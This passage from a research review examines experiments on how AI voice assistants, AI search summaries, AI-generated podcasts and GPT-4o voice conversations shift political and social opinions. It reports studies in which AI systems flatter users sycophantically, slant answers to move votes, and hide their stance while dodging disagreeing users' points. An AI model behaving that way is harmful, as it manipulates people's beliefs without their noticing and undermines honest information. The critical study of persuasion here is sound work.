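Some of the movement was reasonable. Suppose a participant reads that Morrison studied economic geography and Shorten worked as a lawyer, and the device then says that only Shorten has a plan to provide food and shelter for homeless people. A participant who cares about homelessness and has no reason to doubt the device should prefer Shorten. The experiment shows that people believe a plausible statement from a voice assistant about a stranger. This is dangerous when the statement is false, but the experiment does not show that a similar answer would overturn an opinion formed from years of news and conversation.

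The participants also had little reason to resist what they heard or look further, because they could not vote in Australia and neither man's policies would affect them much. They could not check the answer either, because they could ask only the questions on the list. A voter at home could ask a second device, or remember which party each candidate belonged to.

Participants gave their second set of ratings straight after listening, before any other information had competed with the answer, so the ratings can't show how long a shift lasted. A shift that lasts until an election matters much more than one that disappears by the next morning. Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected, because they were asked the same questions before and after a single short answer. The one-answer controls could not reveal this, because half of them would have felt pressure to move one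 way and half the other.

No group read the same answers, which is the main gap in the evidence on the effect of voice itself. The 2022 paper includes an experiment with answer boxes, the short extracts that Google shows above its results. A biased box above search results that were balanced between the candidates produced a VMP of 38.6% among 119 people. Epstein and colleagues point out that all five figures for spoken answers were higher. However, the box experiment used a different Australian election and different wording, and people had up to 15 minutes to explore the balanced results. Any of these differences could explain the lower VMP.

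Epstein and colleagues would answer that undecided voters settle close elections, and that using a foreign election is a way to find them. They also argue that their experiments may understate the effect, because each participant encountered the biased content only once. In ordinary life a voter might hear similar answers for months, and spoken answers leave no record for anyone to examine. On this basis they extrapolated from their results to millions of votes in a US national election.

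The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, has objected to Epstein's earlier claims about search results, arguing that voters "do not make political decisions in a vacuum". They also get political news from television, newspapers and other sources. The same objection applies to the Alexa experiment, which excluded those other sources by design.

### Hearing biased answers three times

In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested the argument about repetition by running the simulated Alexa again in March 2024 with the same two Australian candidates. They analysed data from 477 people, 159 in each of three conditions. Amazon Polly generated the voice, as in the RMIT team's plan.

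This time participants went through three rounds. In each, they chose two questions from a new list of five, heard the answers, and repeated the ratings and the vote. VMP was 72.1% after the first round, 91.2% after the second and 98.6% after the third. Average preference for the favoured candidate rose from −0.09 to 1.99, then 2.72, then 3.09. The control group, whose answers alternated between the candidates, showed no significant shift in voting preference.

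The figures imply that 147 of the 318 people in the two biased conditions (46%) chose the favoured candidate at the start and 292 (92%) did at the end. The VMP of 98.6% is that increase as a percentage of the original 147, not the share of people who changed their vote. Most of the gain came in the first round, after two answers. Few people were left to win over by the third round, so the slowing growth is weak evidence about whether further repetition would matter.

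Only 19.8% of the people who heard six biased answers reported bias, about half the share in the unmasked six-answer group of 2022. The new study also had no mask, so either its answers were less obviously slanted or the breaks between rounds made the pattern harder to notice.

The same paper contains a better clue about ordinary voters, though it comes from an experiment with on-screen search results, not spoken answers. In May 2016, the researchers tested biased search results about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 528 Americans who had not decided how to vote. They rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10. After one search, VMP was 11.5% in one group and 14.3% in another, and it rose to 22.6% in the second group after three searches.

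The 2022 paper used the same imitation of Google with two unfamiliar Australian politicians, and one search without an answer box produced a VMP of 44.1%. The effect was roughly three to four times as large when people knew almost nothing about the candidates, though familiarity may not explain the whole gap because the samples and web pages also differed. If familiarity reduced the effect of spoken answers by the same factor, one answer about familiar candidates might shift a 50–50 split to roughly 56–44. This is a guess from screen data, but even a shift of that size could decide a close election.

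Epstein and colleagues accept several of these limits. They write that the shifts were especially large at least partly because participants did not know the Australian candidates, and that these participants were not typical voters. They add that many real voters know surprisingly little about candidates or issues, and that repetition also increased the effect in the Clinton and Trump experiment. They have no evidence on how long the changes last, a question they consider especially important. They did not preregister their methods.

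### An independent test with AI summaries

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran a similar test. Their evidence comes from text on a screen, not voice, but they addressed two of the problems in the Alexa experiment by using issues that Americans debate instead of unknown politicians, and by showing participants both sides.

The researchers preregistered their two main hypotheses and, in April 2025, recruited 2,004 US adults who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each person saw a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods. Every page listed twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

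About four-fifths of participants also saw a summary of around 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those same results. Xu and colleagues told the model to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms, and placed the summary at the top or in the middle of the page. The remaining 396 people saw the results without a summary. After browsing, everyone rated the practice in question, such as drinking raw milk, on six-point scales.

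| Outcome | Benefit summary against none | Harm summary against none |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the practice | +0.38 (d = 0.25) | −0.40 (d = −0.27) |
| Intention to do it | +0.15 (d = 0.09, not significant) | −0.35 (d = −0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (d = 0.04, not significant) | −0.34 (d = −0.23) |

The effect on attitudes was a little over half as large as the effect of a single Alexa answer (d = 0.42). The two effects are roughly comparable because both studies divided the change by the spread of ratings. The smaller effect here is consistent with the view that the Alexa effect was large partly because listeners knew so little.

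Xu and colleagues' result is in one way more worrying than Epstein's. Every fact in the summary also appeared in the results below it, and people spent about as long on the page whether or not it had a summary. The summary's selection and emphasis changed their attitudes. It is reasonable to learn from a new fact about a stranger, but harder to justify changing one's view because a machine has repeated half of the available evidence.

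Where a summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A harm summary at the top lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more than the same summary in the middle, but the difference was not significant for benefit summaries. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support. Page position doesn't apply to a spoken answer, and a listener who hears only the summary gets none of the twelve results that might offset it.

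Benefit summaries changed attitudes more among people less familiar with the topic, which fits the pattern in Epstein's studies, but familiarity made no clear difference to the effect of harm summaries. Participants rated their familiarity after seeing the page, so the page may have influenced their ratings. Benefit summaries also had more effect on people who trusted AI more.

The experiment shares some of the Alexa study's weaknesses. Participants could not click on the results or choose their own query, and they gave their ratings immediately, in a session that typically lasted under five minutes. Unlike Epstein's participants, they did not rate their attitudes beforehand, so the researchers could compare groups but not measure how much any individual's attitude had changed.

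## One-sided AI-generated podcasts combined with a search page

Few people learn about a controversy from only one source. Someone might hear a slanted audio summary on the way to work and search the web that evening, or the reverse. PC Gamer's *Google is experimenting with AI-generated podcast-like audio summaries* describes an opt-in test in the United States that combined the two, with a pair of AI-generated podcast hosts talking through the results of a search.

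*From SERPs to Sound*, a 2026 experiment by Junjie Wang and three colleagues, measured how people's attitudes changed when they listened to a podcast and viewed a search results page, one after the other. The participants listened to arguments, so the results are evidence about audio. Applying them to voice search means extrapolating, because the participants did not ask a question and hear a reply.

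### How the team made one-sided podcasts

The researchers used NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about documents a user uploads and can turn them into a recorded conversation between two synthetic hosts. For each of six topics, they supplied web pages and made three podcasts, each with a different short instruction. For obesity, they told the tool to focus on the sources that treat obesity as a disease, to focus on the sources that do not, or to balance the two. Two of the researchers separately rated the slant of all 18 podcasts and agreed closely (0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement), though they were judging their own materials.

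Columbia Journalism Review's *Plotting with podcasts*, published after the 2024 US election, warned that people who want to persuade or deceive could use NotebookLM to quickly make free, professional-sounding audio.

In *AI-generated podcasts*, Rettberg (2026) analysed what the hosts say. They chatted in friendly American voices, one lower and one higher, and kept interrupting each other with "right" and "exactly". They were enthusiastic about every document and never objected to a source's claims. Rettberg also generated 20 podcasts from a blank page. In one, the hosts read out part of their instructions, which asked for a detail or quotation that the listener would find memorable or surprising.

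These habits might make a slanted podcast more persuasive than the documents behind it, because the listener hears two speakers agree and remembers a vivid detail. Rettberg studied recordings, not listeners, so this is a guess. The hosts also add material that isn't in the sources, so a podcast may be slanted even when its sources are balanced. For example, when given papers from a Norwegian public university, the hosts said that it relied on tuition fees, although most of its income comes from the government.

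### The Delft experiment

The team reused three topics from Draws and colleagues (phone radiation, social networking sites, and obesity), which it considered moderately controversial. It added three highly controversial ones: admitting more refugees to the United States, carrying guns without a permit, and legal abortion.

The results pages also followed the 2021 design, with five results on each side. The slanted pages used that design's extreme ranking, and the neutral pages used its mixed ranking. The team added an AI-written overview of fewer than 150 words to each page.

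The analysis covered 483 Americans aged 18 to 50. Each was assigned one topic, one slant and one order, and went through these steps:

1. Rate the statement from −3 (strongly opposing) to +3 (strongly supporting).
2. Listen to the podcast or explore the results page, for as long as they wished.
3. Answer five questions about the content, with a small bonus for each correct answer, and rate the statement again.
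4. Move on to the other medium, which had the same slant, and answer questions about it.
5. Rate the statement a last time.

"Supporting" and "opposing" describe whether the content supports or opposes the statement, regardless of the participant's own view. Someone who already opposed legal abortion would agree with the opposing podcast.

### Separating the two changes

Three ratings make it possible to separate what happened during the podcast from what happened during the search. The team used a piecewise model, so called because it splits each person's path into two pieces:

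| Rating | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Before either medium | Starting level |
| After the first medium | Starting level + first change |
| After both media | Starting level + first change + second change |

In the model, the starting level and the two changes can each vary with the order of the media, the slant, how controversial the topic is, and four personal traits, including AI literacy. The model also allows for differences between people and between topics.

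The comparison between groups is a difference in differences. If the average rating rises from 0.5 to 1.3 among people who hear a supporting podcast and from 0.2 to 0.4 among people who hear a neutral one, the estimated effect of the supporting podcast is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. The calculation uses only the change within each group, so the first group's higher starting point does not count as persuasion.

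### What moved attitudes

By the last rating, 283 of the 483 participants (59%) had changed their attitude. Of all participants, about 25% held their original view more strongly, 17% held it less strongly, and 17% had switched sides. These counts do not show whether people moved towards the slant. The study also had no control group that saw and heard nothing, so some of the movement may come from people answering the same question slightly differently each time.

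The comparisons with neutral content are more informative. The table regroups the team's eight contrasts by the medium people were using at the time, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The last column is the supporting figure minus the opposing one, and is positive when attitudes followed the slant.

| Medium | Supporting, compared with neutral | Opposing, compared with neutral | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
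| Podcast, heard first | +0.64 (0.02 to 1.25) | −0.44 (−1.00 to 0.12) | 1.08 |
| Podcast, heard second | +0.17 (−0.23 to 0.57) | −0.51 (−0.93 to −0.12) | 0.68 |
| Results page, seen first | −0.16 (−0.58 to 0.29) | +0.35 (−0.22 to 0.85) | −0.51 |
| Results page, seen second | −0.28 (−0.63 to 0.01) | −0.17 (−0.58 to 0.20) | −0.12 |

All four podcast figures are in the direction of the slant, compared with one of the four results-page figures. The only two statistically significant results are for podcasts. A supporting podcast heard first raised attitudes by 0.64 points more than a neutral one (p = 0.04), and an opposing podcast heard after the search lowered them by 0.51 points more (p = 0.02).

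The paper mentions no correction for multiple testing. If slant had no effect, eight independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about a third of the time. That figure is approximate here because the eight tests share neutral groups and so are not fully independent. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by eight, giving a threshold of about 0.006, which neither result meets. The consistent direction of the podcast figures is some reason to believe in an effect, but its size is very uncertain. The interval for the supporting podcast runs from almost nothing to more than a point on a seven-point scale.

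The researchers suggest that agreement with a statement may have fallen after opposing content because of reactance, which means pushing back against an attempt to persuade. A simpler explanation is that the arguments against the statement persuaded people.

The search page may also have undone part of the podcast's effect. People who had first heard a supporting podcast dropped by 0.28 points, relative to the neutral group, after seeing a page with five opposing results. This is a little under half of the original gain, but the interval just includes zero, and the drop could partly reflect the tendency of a group that happens to score high on one rating to score lower on the next. People who had first heard an opposing podcast did not move back in the same way.

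### Did it matter which came first?

The paper's main finding is that people who heard the podcast before searching changed their attitudes more than people who searched first. Its evidence is a coefficient of −0.376 for the search-first group (p = 0.034, 95% CI −0.72 to −0.03).

In the model, that coefficient belongs to the starting level, so it describes a difference in how favourable the two groups were before anyone had heard or read anything. The adjustments that would show a difference in the first or second change were not significant. The researchers acknowledge this when they write that the order "primarily influenced baseline attitudes", but the order of two later tasks cannot influence a rating that people gave beforehand. The most likely explanation is a chance difference between the groups, and the effect was small (d = −0.10).

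The simple counts don't support the headline either. Of the 243 people who heard the podcast first, 142 (58.4%) showed some change, compared with 141 of the 240 who searched first (58.8%).

Even a significant difference in average change would have been hard to interpret, because shifts towards opposite slants can cancel out. Draws and colleagues avoided this problem by ignoring the direction of change. Showing that hearing the podcast first makes people more persuadable requires comparing the gap between the supporting and opposing groups across orders.

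The published contrasts allow a rough version of that comparison. When the two changes are added together, people who heard the podcast first ended up 0.36 points above the neutral group if the content was supporting and 0.61 below it if the content was opposing, a gap of 0.97. For people who searched first, the sums are +0.01 and −0.16, a gap of 0.17. The difference between these gaps fits the idea that a podcast has more influence on people who have not yet searched, and is better evidence for it than the coefficient the researchers used. But they did not report a test of this difference, and the individual figures are so imprecise that chance could account for much of it.

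The finding on controversy has the same weakness. The paper reports that people changed more on the moderately controversial topics, but the relevant coefficient (−0.66 in the first change) shows only that ratings on those topics, which started 0.80 points higher, rose less, or fell more, than ratings on the others. The percentages of people who changed are consistent with the paper's claim, at 62.5% on the moderately controversial topics and 54.5% on the more controversial ones.

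None of the four personal traits made a detectable difference to how much attitudes changed. The traits were AI literacy, intellectual humility, enjoyment of effortful thinking, and engagement with the task.

### Medium and type of bias changed together

The podcasts and the search pages were biased in different ways, so the results in the table cannot show that listening persuades people and reading does not. A slanted page still gave each side five results and changed only their order, while a slanted podcast concentrated on one side's sources. In the terms used for spoken passages, the page mainly tested order and the podcast tested proportion.

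Draws and colleagues had already found that the order of on-screen search results made little difference to people who read both sides. A written article with the podcast's slant might therefore have changed people's views just as much. The AI overview may have weakened the search page's slant further. The researchers' example prompt was for a short overview of all ten sources that favoured neither side, so some participants may have read a fair summary and stopped there.

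A cleaner experiment would vary the medium and whether the content is one-sided independently. One group would hear a one-sided podcast and another would read its transcript. A third would hear a version that covered both sides but put one of them first, and a fourth would read that version's transcript.

### An earlier comparison of podcasts, summaries and results pages

*How do AI-generated Podcasts Influence the Opinions of Users on Debated Topics?* (Wang, 2025), a preregistered master's thesis from Delft, comes closer to that. It used the same six topics, slightly reworded, but gave each person only one medium. Its 3 × 3 design varied the medium (a results page, a written summary or a podcast) and the slant (for, against or neither). NotebookLM produced both the summaries and the podcasts, with similar instructions about which sources to focus on. Wang recruited 324 people, and each did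 one moderately controversial topic followed by one highly controversial topic. After Wang removed inattentive participants, 578 before-and-after pairs of ratings remained.

| Medium | Pairs of ratings | Share showing any change | Average change in either direction | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results page | 192 | 46.9% | 0.82 | 43 seconds |
| Written summary | 196 | 46.4% | 0.90 | 67 seconds |
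| Podcast | 190 | 55.8% | 0.94 | 602 seconds |

Attitudes moved towards the slant in all three media. Slant accounted for about 6% of the variation in attitude change (F = 20.19, p < 0.001), while medium accounted for about 0.2% (F = 0.65, p = 0.52). Wang had predicted that podcasts would have the most influence and concluded that the data did not support this.

Wang's main test of the medium used signed changes in ratings, so even large shifts after podcasts could again have cancelled out if they went in opposite directions. The thesis also reports a better test, of whether slant had a larger effect in some media than in others, which found no sign of a difference (F = 0.57, p = 0.69). However, with only 60 to 68 pairs of ratings for each combination of medium and slant, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. Ratings changed in about nine percentage points more cases with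 podcasts than with the other media, which may be worth testing in a larger sample.

The comparison between summaries and podcasts is the most useful part for understanding voice search, because the same tool produced both and they were similarly one-sided. People spent about nine times as long on the podcast as on the summary, but both changed attitudes by about the same amount. If a minute of reading changes attitudes as much as ten minutes of listening, speech has no obvious persuasive advantage, and the extra length seems to add little.

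A separate experiment with 500 people supports the same conclusion. In *AI-Podcast Misinformation*, an AI-generated podcast that falsely raised concerns about nanoparticles in sunscreen increased mistaken beliefs about as much as a misleading article did.

Wang also found signs that the opening of a podcast matters most. People played the early parts more often than later ones, and some stopped within three minutes although the podcasts lasted more than ten. Those who stopped early did not differ significantly in attitude change from those who listened longer (p = 0.16). Listeners chose when to stop, so this does not prove that the first three minutes were enough, but it resembles the finding with the simulated Alexa that the first answer got most of the votes.

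The thesis suggests that podcasts may feed confirmation bias, because people who already supported a statement became 0.22 points more favourable after a supporting podcast. But people who already opposed a statement moved 0.53 points towards supporting it after an opposing podcast, which contradicts this explanation. Participants in general tended to move back towards the middle (a correlation of −0.36 between starting view and change), which may explain the opponents' movement better than the podcasts' content does.

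Participants may have listened more closely than they would at home. In a small pilot, none of the six people who heard a podcast changed their attitude. Wang then added a tutorial, questions about the content, and a bonus for answering all the questions correctly, which gave participants a reason to concentrate that someone half-listening while cooking doesn't have.

### How a podcast differs from a spoken answer

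The most obvious difference between these podcasts and the simulated Alexa is length. The podcasts ran for over ten minutes, long enough for examples, repetition and a story, whereas Alexa gave a few sentences at a time. Participants in the 2026 experiment described podcasts as engaging and easy to remember but hard to check against sources. When asked how they would prefer to learn about a topic, 58% chose a podcast and a results page together, 24% a podcast alone and 19% a results page alone.

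A podcast also has two voices. When one host makes a point and the other replies "exactly", the reply sounds like a second opinion, though the same system wrote both parts. A single-voice assistant cannot create that impression. Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of speakers, so nobody can say how much of the effect depended on having two.

The podcasts in both Delft studies were recordings, so participants could not question the hosts. They also had not asked for the information. A person who asks an assistant a question has chosen the subject and can ask another. However, a recording lets the listener pause, skip or replay a passage, and some of Wang's participants jumped between parts.

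Google's product now offers a format closer to voice search than the one the researchers tested. Google's *Generate Audio Overview in NotebookLM* lists The Brief, in which one speaker gives the key points in under two minutes, and The Debate, in which two hosts argue different perspectives. The two-host conversation that Rettberg analysed is still the default. A slanted Brief would be a much better stand-in for a spoken answer than a ten-minute podcast, and researchers could compare it with a Debate made from the same documents.

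In December 2024, Google also introduced a way for NotebookLM listeners to "join" a podcast and interrupt the hosts with spoken questions (*NotebookLM gets a new look, audio interactivity and a premium version*). The hosts answer from the uploaded sources, so if those all favour one side, asking for the opposing case may not produce much of one. By September 2026 the tool had been renamed Gemini Notebook and offered real-time voice conversations, according to Miranda's *Gemini Notebook (NotebookLM) suma una de las funciones más útiles para estudiar* (2026). A listener who can object might resist a slanted account more easily, or might hear each objection answered and end up more convinced.

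## Ten-minute spoken conversations with an AI that holds a stance

Unlike a podcast or a scripted answer, an assistant that runs on a large language model can react to its listener. If someone calls zoos cruel, it may concede the point, dispute it or change the subject. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) measured how about ten minutes of such conversation affects people's opinions. Participants spoke and listened throughout, so the study is direct evidence about voice. It is less direct evidence about search, because people joined to discuss a topic rather than to look something up.

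### How the conversations worked

The researchers recruited 616 UK adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant rated feminism on an 11-point scale from 0 ("not gone far enough") to 10 ("gone too far"). The average was 4.7, with opinions spread across the whole scale. Feminism, unlike the Australian politicians in the Alexa experiment, was a subject most participants probably already had a view on.

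Three of the four randomly assigned groups then talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. Conversations averaged about 1,300 words. The researchers gave the model the topic and told it to keep its replies short and the conversation going. For one group, they also told it that it supported the position that feminism had not gone far enough, and for another, that feminism had gone too far. In both cases they asked it to "maintain your stance, if tenable". They assigned it no stance for the third group. None of the instructions mentioned persuasion. The fourth group, the controls, recorded a short statement of their own views instead of talking to an AI. Everyone then answered the feminism question again.

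One program turned the participant's speech into text, GPT-4o wrote a reply, and another program read the reply aloud in a voice set to sound cheerful and positive. GPT-4o therefore received only the words, without the tone of voice that might have shown doubt or annoyance. Participants could interrupt the spoken replies.

### How far opinions moved

Negative numbers in the table mean movement towards "not far enough".

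| Group | People | Average change | Effect compared with controls | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 164 | −0.22 | | |
| No stance | 164 | −0.54 | −0.37 | −0.66 to −0.09 |
| "Not far enough" | 151 | −1.13 | −0.96 | −1.29 to −0.64 |
| "Too far" | 137 | +0.18 | +0.38 | 0.14 to 0.62 |

The effects come from a regression that adjusts for each person's starting opinion, and they apply to someone who began at the midpoint of 5, so they differ slightly from what simple subtraction would give. The controls' opinions shifted by −0.22 just from recording their thoughts. Without the controls as a comparison, the "too far" conversations would appear to have almost no effect.

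Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of starting opinions (about 2.7) gives 0.36 for "not far enough" and 0.14 for each of the other two. The 0.36 effect falls between those of the one-sided AI summaries on attitudes and of a single Alexa answer. The designs differ too much for a close comparison, but 0.36 is large for a subject that people have argued about for years.

The effect of the "not far enough" model also depended on a participant's starting opinion. For each point above the midpoint that a participant started, the model moved them a further 0.25 points down the scale. According to the regression, it would shift someone who started at 8 by −1.71 and someone who started at 2 by −0.21. The model with no assigned stance would shift them by −0.73 and −0.01. Starting opinion made no clear difference to the effect of the "too far" model (p = 0.135).

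People who already agree with an AI have less room to move towards it, so Frantzi and colleagues repeated the analysis without participants who had started near the ends of the scale, and the results held. When they used a statistical model designed for scales with fixed ends, however, the link with starting opinion disappeared for the no-stance group. The link is well supported only for the "not far enough" group.

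Individual changes varied widely around the averages. They were twice as spread out in the "not far enough" group as among controls, so some people must have moved much further than a point. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in written conversations with GPT-5, in which participants gave a new rating after every message. About half of them hardly moved. The rest shifted a good deal early on and then drifted part of the way back.

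### The pull of a model with no assigned stance

The no-stance result matters most for ordinary use, because people who ask an assistant about feminism don't usually tell it what stance to take. Frantzi and colleagues interpret the shift of −0.37 as a sign that GPT-4o leaned towards "not far enough" by default. Agreement with the user doesn't explain the shift well, because it would have left sceptics of feminism where they were or made them more sceptical. In the main analysis, the sceptics moved most in the other direction.

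The default also changes how the other two results compare. Frantzi and colleagues emphasise that the "not far enough" model moved opinion more than twice as far as the "too far" model, which is true relative to controls. Relative to the no-stance model, however, the instruction to support "not far enough" moved opinion by another −0.59 points, and the instruction to support "too far" moved it by +0.75, so the unwelcome "too far" stance was no less effective. Two sentences of instruction were enough to cancel the default and move opinion the other way.

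Opinion seems to have shifted towards "not far enough" in all three kinds of conversation, and the model's leaning may not be the only reason. The controls moved the same way after a short recording, so ten minutes of thinking about feminism might have moved them further without any AI. The researchers also point out that feminism has strong social approval in Britain and that good arguments against it may be scarcer. Another control group that spent ten minutes answering an interviewer who offered no arguments would help to separate these explanations.

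Part of what looks like a model's own opinion may be a guess about its audience. In an experiment reported in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), researchers asked text models which answer they thought a questioner wanted. With no information about the questioner, the models picked the answer associated with Democrats 75% of the time on average, and the Republican one 11% of the time. GPT-4o had less to guess in the feminism experiment, because participants told it what they thought.

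Leanings also differ between models. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) covers six models that wrote texts on 107 issues in the Swedish election of 2026. GPT took a consistent line on 84 of them, but it was neutral or ambivalent on 77 of those. Grok came out purely in favour more often than any other model. When researchers asked for a text on a particular side, at least half of the responses took that side for 97% or more of the propositions. A leaning found in GPT-4o may therefore be absent from a newer assistant, but there is little sign that newer models are harder to steer.

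### What the model did with each stance

To find out how the model argued, Frantzi and colleagues had a second AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify all 452 transcripts. It looked for six techniques:

- **Validation** is enthusiastic praise for what the participant said.
- **Evidence** means a fact, statistic or example that the participant had not mentioned.
- **Questions** counts only leading questions, which take a premise for granted.
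- **Hedging** is cautious or humble wording.
- **Pivoting** means avoiding an argument by changing the subject.
- **Reframing** gives the participant's point a different meaning or cause.

Gemini also judged whether GPT-4o addressed the reasons participants first gave for their view. If someone told the "too far" model that women still do most of the housework, a reply about who does the housework would engage with that reason, while a reply about the pressures on men would be a pivot.

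| Share of conversations | No stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 73% | 98% | 88% |
| Hedging | 56% | 66% | 89% |
| Pivoting | 27% | 21% | 55% |
| Addressed the participant's reasons | 74.4% | 84.8% | 51.8% |

Validation and reframing appeared in nearly every conversation, whatever the stance.

GPT-4o's two stances differed most in how often it addressed the reasons of people who disagreed with it. When it supported "not far enough", it addressed the reasons of 95.0% of participants who agreed and 82.7% of those who disagreed. When it supported "too far", it addressed the reasons of 91.7% of those who agreed but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. People who disagreed with the "too far" model would usually have heard a friendly reply about something else.

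Frantzi and colleagues suggest that the model argues more coherently for positions that match its training, which would give those positions an advantage regardless of merit. A simpler explanation for some of the evasion is that they told the model to hold its stance "if tenable", so GPT-4o may have hedged and changed the subject once it treated the position as hard to defend. Without those two words, the model might argue against feminism more firmly, and perhaps more persuasively.

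The lead coder classified 57 transcripts by hand and held back 19 of them to test Gemini's classifications. The two agreed on 92.1% of judgements in the test. Agreement was lowest for evidence, at 16 of the 19 transcripts, so the difference between 98% and 88% in that category is somewhat doubtful. The coder found pivoting in three test transcripts and Gemini in only one, too small a sample to validate with much confidence a count that more than doubled in the "too far" group. Classification errors are much less likely to explain the 67-point gap in addressing people's reasons.

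In the "not far enough" conversations, validation, evidence and reframing tended to occur together (correlations of 0.57 to 0.66), which the researchers interpreted as a sign of integrated argument. This finding looks weaker given that almost all of those 151 conversations contained all three, so a handful of odd transcripts could have produced the whole pattern. For example, the correlation between evidence and reframing would be 0.66 if three conversations lacked evidence and three lacked reframing, including two that lacked both.

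Nor do the transcripts show which technique changed anyone's mind. The researchers assigned the stance at random, but not the evidence or the hedging.

### Praise and persuasion

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or avoid challenging the user. Researchers measure it in very different ways. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that counted agreement with false facts, support for a user's political opinions, approval of a user's conduct in a personal conflict, and failure to question the framing of a user's request for advice.

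Frantzi and colleagues looked at manner as well as content. They told Gemini to call a conversation sycophantic if it showed at least two signs from a list. The signs included five or more instances of excessive praise, objections that the model dropped when the participant resisted, and objections phrased as if they extended the participant's point. A model can meet this definition while arguing against the participant. For example, it might call a remark about unfair divorce courts really insightful, then suggest that the real cause is the old expectation that women look after children.

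By this standard, 98.2% of the no-stance conversations were sycophantic, as were 87.4% of the "not far enough" ones and 86.9% of the "too far" ones. The choice of model probably contributed, since Frantzi and colleagues picked GPT-4o partly because earlier research had found it especially sycophantic. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a later update to GPT-4o for being "noticeably more sycophantic".

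Sycophancy had no detectable relation to opinion change (b = −0.05, p = 0.839). There was also no sign that praise made supporters of feminism more supportive or sceptics more sceptical (p = 0.154).

This null result is weak evidence that sycophancy had no effect, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from about −0.54 to +0.44, which includes an effect as large as that of the "too far" instruction. The regression also tests only for movement up or down the feminism scale, so if praise made both stances more convincing, the opposite shifts could have cancelled out. Frantzi and colleagues report no test of whether sycophantic conversations moved people further towards the model's stance.

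Other research gives some support to the idea that a pleasant manner is not enough to change opinions. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment on conversational AI, a warmer style did not raise trust, and warmth on its own made the assistant less persuasive.

Sycophancy was, however, associated with a better opinion of the conversation. On 11-point scales, people in sycophantic conversations rated the model's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs and 1.70 points more persuasive, and reported feeling 1.90 points more positive afterwards. Prior agreement may explain some of this, since a participant who agreed with GPT-4o from the start would have given it more to praise and would have reported a close match with their own beliefs anyway.

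Experiments with text chat are consistent with this. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that users clearly preferred AI that validated them, and *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that participants in earlier research trusted sycophantic models more and thought them less biased. But according to *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), experiments have shown that sycophancy lowers trust when the system is also very friendly, because the agreement seems fake or manipulative. A cheerful voice that keeps praising the user comes close to that combination. Even so, participants in the feminism experiment rated their feelings after the conversation 7.1 out of 10 on average.

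In newer voice products, how a person speaks may also affect how much the system gives in to them. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026), which involved no human listeners, tested models that process audio without first transcribing it. Playing the same speech faster or slower changed the sycophancy scores of two models, though the trend with speed was weak.

### Why the influence is hard to notice

Of the 452 people who talked to GPT-4o, 63% said it had supported their view and only 18% said it had opposed it. But 288 of them talked to a model with an assigned stance, and their starting opinions covered the whole scale, so probably many more than 18% spent the ten minutes with a model assigned to the other side. Users may not recognize an objection when it begins with a compliment and sounds like an addition to their own idea.

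People's sense of having been persuaded was also a poor guide to how far their opinions had moved. They rated the conversations about equally persuasive whichever stance the model held, although opinions moved two and a half times as far in one group as in the other. Frantzi and colleagues call this the model's "conversational poker face", because its warmth stayed the same while its arguments got worse.

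GPT-4o's praise may have hidden its stance, much as a single opposing answer hid the simulated Alexa's, though nobody designed the praise to do this. People discount a source they think is partisan, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found with written conversations about economics. Listeners who believe the assistant is on their side have no reason to discount what it says. Speech probably makes the slant harder to notice, because listeners can't go back through a text and count how often the assistant changed the subject.

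### Other models, topics and voices

OpenAI has since retired GPT-4o. Feminism is also an unusual topic, because approving of it is the respectable position in Britain. Some participants may have come to think it had gone too far but been reluctant to tell researchers. Others may have thought so all along and felt free to admit it once the AI had said it. In both cases, the ratings would misstate how much their beliefs had changed.

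Moore and colleagues' experiment extends the evidence slightly, to a newer model and other topics. In 24 of their conversations, US participants spoke with GPT-5 about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 acted as a persuader and always argued for the side opposite to the participant's first rating. Participants' beliefs moved further towards GPT-5's side than those of nine controls, who had talked about an unrelated subject (p = 0.002). The participants could also see a transcript on the screen, so the experiment did not test listening alone.

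A much larger experiment varied the voice. *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* (Preece) describes phone conversations in which AI agents tried to change the political views of 4,300 people. All the agents used the same prompt, and the researchers randomly gave each one a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. The two kinds of voice were equally persuasive overall, but only female-sounding voices were less persuasive when they took positions that conflicted with gender stereotypes. Frantzi and colleagues used one voice for everyone. If listeners heard the voice as male or female, that could have helped one stance on feminism and harmed the other, so part of the difference between the groups might come from the voice rather than the arguments.

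Spoken debate with an AI can also affect how people think without necessarily changing what they believe. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), business students argued cases against an AI that took the opposing side, and the spoken sessions were associated with a wider range of ideas. The students chose whether to speak or type, so those who felt more talkative or inventive that day may have chosen to speak.

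### How long the shift lasts

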